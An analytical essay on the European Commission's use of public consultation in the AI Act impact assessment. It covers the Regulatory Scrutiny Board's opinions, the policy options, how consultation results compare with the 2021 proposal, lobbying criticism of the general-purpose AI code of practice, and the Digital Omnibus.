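The impact assessment needed a positive opinion from the Regulatory Scrutiny Board before the commissioners could decide on the AI Act. Officials submitted a draft in November 2020, and the Board gave it a negative opinion after a meeting on 16 December. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) contains both that opinion and the positive one that followed in March 2021.

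In its negative opinion, the Board named three significant shortcomings. The draft did not explain how the law would fit with other AI initiatives, especially on liability, said too little about what each option contained, and left open whether the costs would keep small firms out of the market. The use of the consultation came later, as the sixth of seven points to improve. The Board wanted officials to reflect the views of different groups, "including SMEs [small and medium-sized firms] and relevant minority views", and to discuss them in a more balanced way. The Board probably would not have rejected the draft for this alone.

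Officials sent a revised draft in February 2021. The Board's second opinion asked only for a better explanation of the cost estimates. It did not mention the consultation, which suggests that the Board found the changes good enough.

### What officials changed

Annex 1 of the impact assessment lists the Board's criticisms and the Commission's answers. Officials added breakdowns of stakeholder views by group on subjects including the need for regulation, costs, the definition of AI, limiting the rules to high-risk AI, and biometric identification. Many of these breakdowns appear in boxes next to the policy choice they concern.

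One breakdown is probably wrong, and it concerns SMEs, whose views the Board had asked for by name. According to the box on the need for new rules, 16% of SMEs considered current law sufficient. The same box puts SMEs at 13% of all respondents who held that view, and they made up about 7% of the sample. Since only 3% of all respondents held it, the share among SMEs should be about

3% × 13 ÷ 7 ≈ 6%.

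Rounding cannot explain the gap. The 16% may be a misprint for 6%. If so, the box overstated the share of small firms content with existing law by a factor of almost three.

The Board's complaint about the options may have helped respondents more than its complaint about balance. To address the complaint about options, officials added a table of discarded alternatives and explained in the text why they had rejected them. The alternatives included a complete ban on biometric identification in public spaces and several other bans that NGOs had requested, such as one on predictive policing.

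### What Annex 2 covers

Annex 2, the synopsis report, is about fifteen pages long and mostly covers the White Paper consultation. It leaves out the part of the questionnaire on promoting AI. It identifies some coordinated answers, such as one from four carmakers, but does not analyse them separately.

The wording of Annex 2 sometimes goes further than the questionnaire. Between 83% and 91% of respondents rated each of six possible requirements "important" or "very important". Annex 2 presents these ratings as "agreement to introduce compulsory requirements", but respondents could consider a requirement important without wanting it to be compulsory.

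The annex gives much less detail on the other consultation activities, which is a real gap in a synopsis report. Officials held workshops on conformity assessment, biometrics, standards, the requirements for high-risk AI and children's rights, and an expert group discussed surveillance technology for law enforcement. Annex 2 gives the dates and, for most of them, the kinds of participants, but not what anyone argued. The Commission also took part in more than 50 seminars and "numerous" meetings, which the annex covers in a single sentence.

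Annex 2 also hardly explains how the Commission used the input, and readers have to look for the reasons in the main text.

The annex does summarise the comments on the inception impact assessment, which came from a very different mix of respondents. Of the 130 respondents, 83 were companies or business associations (64%, against 29% for the White Paper) and only seven were EU citizens. Most of the 130 had already answered the White Paper questionnaire.

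### Five options and the views cited for them

The impact assessment cites stakeholder views unevenly across the five options.

| Option | What it involved | Stakeholder views cited alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A voluntary label for trustworthy AI | Whether current law is sufficient; the definition of AI; the importance of the requirements |
| 2 | Separate rules for particular sectors or uses | Biometric identification; bans requested by more than 60 NGOs |
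| 3 | One law with binding requirements for high-risk AI | The limit to high-risk AI; conformity assessment; supervised test environments |
| 3+ | Option 3 with voluntary codes of conduct for other AI | The usefulness of a voluntary label |
| 4 | Binding requirements for all AI | None |

Because the policy options were written after the questionnaire, officials had to match the answers to them. Some of the 30.6% who doubted that rules should stop at high-risk AI presumably wanted something like Option 4, but their answers appear as opposition to Option 3.

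The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) includes the question "Who supports which option?" but does not really answer it. It reports that all the main groups saw gaps in the law or wanted new legislation, and that industry and public authorities favoured limiting regulation to high-risk AI, while citizens and civil society were more likely to oppose this limit. It does not mention respondents' views on biometric identification, labelling or conformity assessment.

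Officials compared the options on effectiveness, cost, consistency with other EU policies and proportionality, but not on popularity. They estimated that complying with Option 4 would cost companies around €3 billion by 2025, compared with €100 million to €500 million for Option 3. The Option 3 estimate assumes that only 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Officials chose Option 3+, mainly because it would limit compulsory costs to the riskiest uses.

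The European Commission writes at the start of the impact assessment that the public consultation showed support for a European legal framework for AI. This is defensible if the supporters include respondents who only wanted existing laws changed.

### Four results and what became of them

The proposal of April 2021 followed the most common answer on some points and departed from it on others.

| Subject | White Paper questionnaire | Comments on the inception impact assessment | Proposal |
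|---|---|---|---|
| Limit to high-risk AI | 42.5% in favour, 30.6% doubtful | Over 90% of those who addressed it, if a law was needed at all | Adopted the limit, with a few duties for other AI |
| Voluntary label | 50.5% found it useful | Nearly 75% of those who addressed it were against | Dropped it for codes of conduct |
| Biometric identification in public | 29.2% for waiting until EU rules exist, 28.1% for a ban | No figures | Banned some uses, with exceptions |
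| Conformity assessment | 62% for checks before and after sale | Over half of those who addressed it wanted self-assessment plus later checks | Checks before and after sale, mostly self-assessment before |

On the first, second and fourth subjects, the proposal is closer to the smaller, business-heavy round of comments than to the questionnaire responses. NGOs also disliked the label, and officials had their own reasons for each decision, so this does not show that businesses determined the outcome.

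The Commission rejected the label because it could be too complex and costly for small firms, and because customers might confuse it with the CE mark that high-risk systems would carry. It also cited "mixed reactions" in the consultation, which is a fair description if the position papers are included, since sceptics outnumbered supporters there. The decision went against the questionnaire responses as well as the Council, which had called for a label, and the European Parliament, which had envisaged one.

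Conformity assessment is harder to classify. The proposal adopted the most popular answer on when to check a system, but that answer left open who should do the checking. More respondents favoured an outside body than self-assessment, although businesses preferred self-assessment. The proposal required an outside body for products that already needed one under safety law, and for remote biometric identification unless the provider had applied official technical standards. Other providers could check their own systems. Officials argued that few people yet had the expertise to audit AI, which was a reasonable concern in 2021 but also suited industry.

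The impact assessment attributes the demand for a complete ban on biometric identification to "some civil society organisations", but according to the box on the subject, 55.4% of citizens wanted a ban, compared with 29.5% of civil society. If these percentages include everyone who replied, citizens supplied about 225 of the 341 votes for a ban, and support among everyone else was only about 14%. An official who counted all replies equally would have found a ban nearly tied for first place, but giving more weight to organisations than to individuals would have made demand for it seem low.

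The proposal prohibited police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing children, preventing terrorist attacks or locating suspects in serious crimes. The Commission argued that a complete ban would rule out these uses. Supporters of a complete ban clearly did not get what they wanted. It is less clear whether the 29.2% who wanted to wait for EU guidelines or legislation did, because the proposal was EU legislation but their answer had not let them say how strict it should be.

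### Did the replies change anything?

A match between the proposal and the replies does not prove that the replies influenced the proposal. The White Paper had already suggested limiting compulsory rules to high-risk AI, and the questionnaire asked people about that idea. The Commission would probably have proposed the limit even without their replies.

The Commission dropped the voluntary label and the White Paper's two-part test for high-risk AI, which began with a list of risky sectors. It now argued that a system's sector was a poor guide to its risk, since courts, for example, can use AI for harmless document management. Most questionnaire respondents who gave a view had supported each idea, but written submissions were more critical. At least 19 position papers called the two-part test inadequate.

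Officials may therefore have paid more attention to arguments than to totals, as their guidelines allowed. But two cases are too few to be confident of this, and the Commission could have reached the same conclusions through its own legal work or in meetings that Annex 2 does not describe.

### The criticism that companies had privileged access

Those meetings are central to the criticism from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that researches and campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, which argues that large companies have privileged access to officials. If this is true, even a balanced summary of the public replies would do little to correct it, because companies would be making their case elsewhere. Annex 2 does not break the meetings down by participant, so it neither supports nor refutes the claim for 2020.

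The group's more detailed evidence concerns the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that helps companies comply with the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential lobbying paper from early 2025, in which Meta called the code's second draft "regulatory overreach". The group published its investigation with LobbyControl, a German organisation. They concluded that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process", according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code.

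Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) make a similar complaint in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. They say nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part in four expert-led working groups, but the Commission then gave a few leading US companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end. The Commission says in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that independent experts prepared the code in a process open to many stakeholders. These accounts could both be true, because the Commission could have given some companies private access alongside the open process.

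There is also a case for meeting these companies separately. The code is voluntary, so it achieves little unless the main developers sign it, and they know most about what is technically feasible. But their signatures and expertise also give them leverage that a rights group doesn't have, which is a good reason to publish what they asked for. To show that lobbying weakened the code, a researcher would have to match the companies' demands to changes between drafts and rule out other explanations. Even if someone showed this convincingly, we would learn little about the 2020 consultation, which concerned different rules and used a different procedure.

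### Legal drafting as a filter

Lake offers an explanation based on how demands are phrased, not on who had access. A law has to specify who must do what and how authorities will enforce it, so demands already phrased as duties or procedures can go into it fairly easily. Broad ethical or economic aims tend to drop out, whoever proposes them.

To test this, Lake used fixed word patterns to pick out sentences that expressed a policy belief, about 9% of the total, from 326 of 440 position papers. An algorithm then sorted the papers into six groups by the themes they stressed, and Lake measured how closely each group's mix of themes resembled that of the White Paper and of the final 2024 Act. From the White Paper to the Act, papers focused on regulatory design and oversight kept most of their resemblance. Those focused on industry's concerns or on innovation lost the most, and those focused on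 rights fell in between.

The impact assessment contains some direct support for the theory. Officials left environmental and social well-being out of the requirements because they considered these aims too vague for a legal act and too hard to put into practice. When respondents named other high-risk uses, the most common answer was autonomous weapons and defence, with at least 41 mentions. But the Commission excluded purely military AI because it falls under EU foreign and security policy.

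Other decisions fit this explanation less well. Some respondents wanted users of high-risk AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it. A law can easily impose such a concrete duty, but the Commission left it out, saying that data protection law already required a similar assessment. The final Act imposes the duty on some users, so its legal form was not the obstacle.

Lake's measure also has a serious weakness because it compares themes, mostly without accounting for which side a paper took. Papers for and against conformity assessment can both resemble a law that covers it at length. The measure also can't detect when a company persuaded legislators to leave something out. The finding that industry papers lost the most resemblance to the law is therefore poor evidence that industry failed to persuade legislators.

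Almost any regulation will also contain more about procedures and less about economic strategy than a White Paper, so some of the shift would have appeared whatever respondents had written. Lake acknowledges that the two kinds of document differ and that the results cannot establish causes. Lake nevertheless states that the pattern was already present in the Commission's 2021 proposal, which the thesis did not analyse. By 2024, Parliament and the Council had spent three years amending that text.

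### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, amended the Act and postponed its duties for high-risk AI. The Commission had invited comments in autumn 2025 and proposed the amendments that November. It published a staff working document, which also covered the consultation. It did not publish an impact assessment because it regarded the amendments as targeted and technical.

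Civil society groups objected to the lack of an impact assessment. Their objection was reasonable, because delaying the Act's main obligations by more than a year is a substantial policy choice with obvious alternatives, such as a shorter delay or none. Without an assessment, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board had nothing to review, so it could not ask for a more balanced account of stakeholders' views as it had in 2020.
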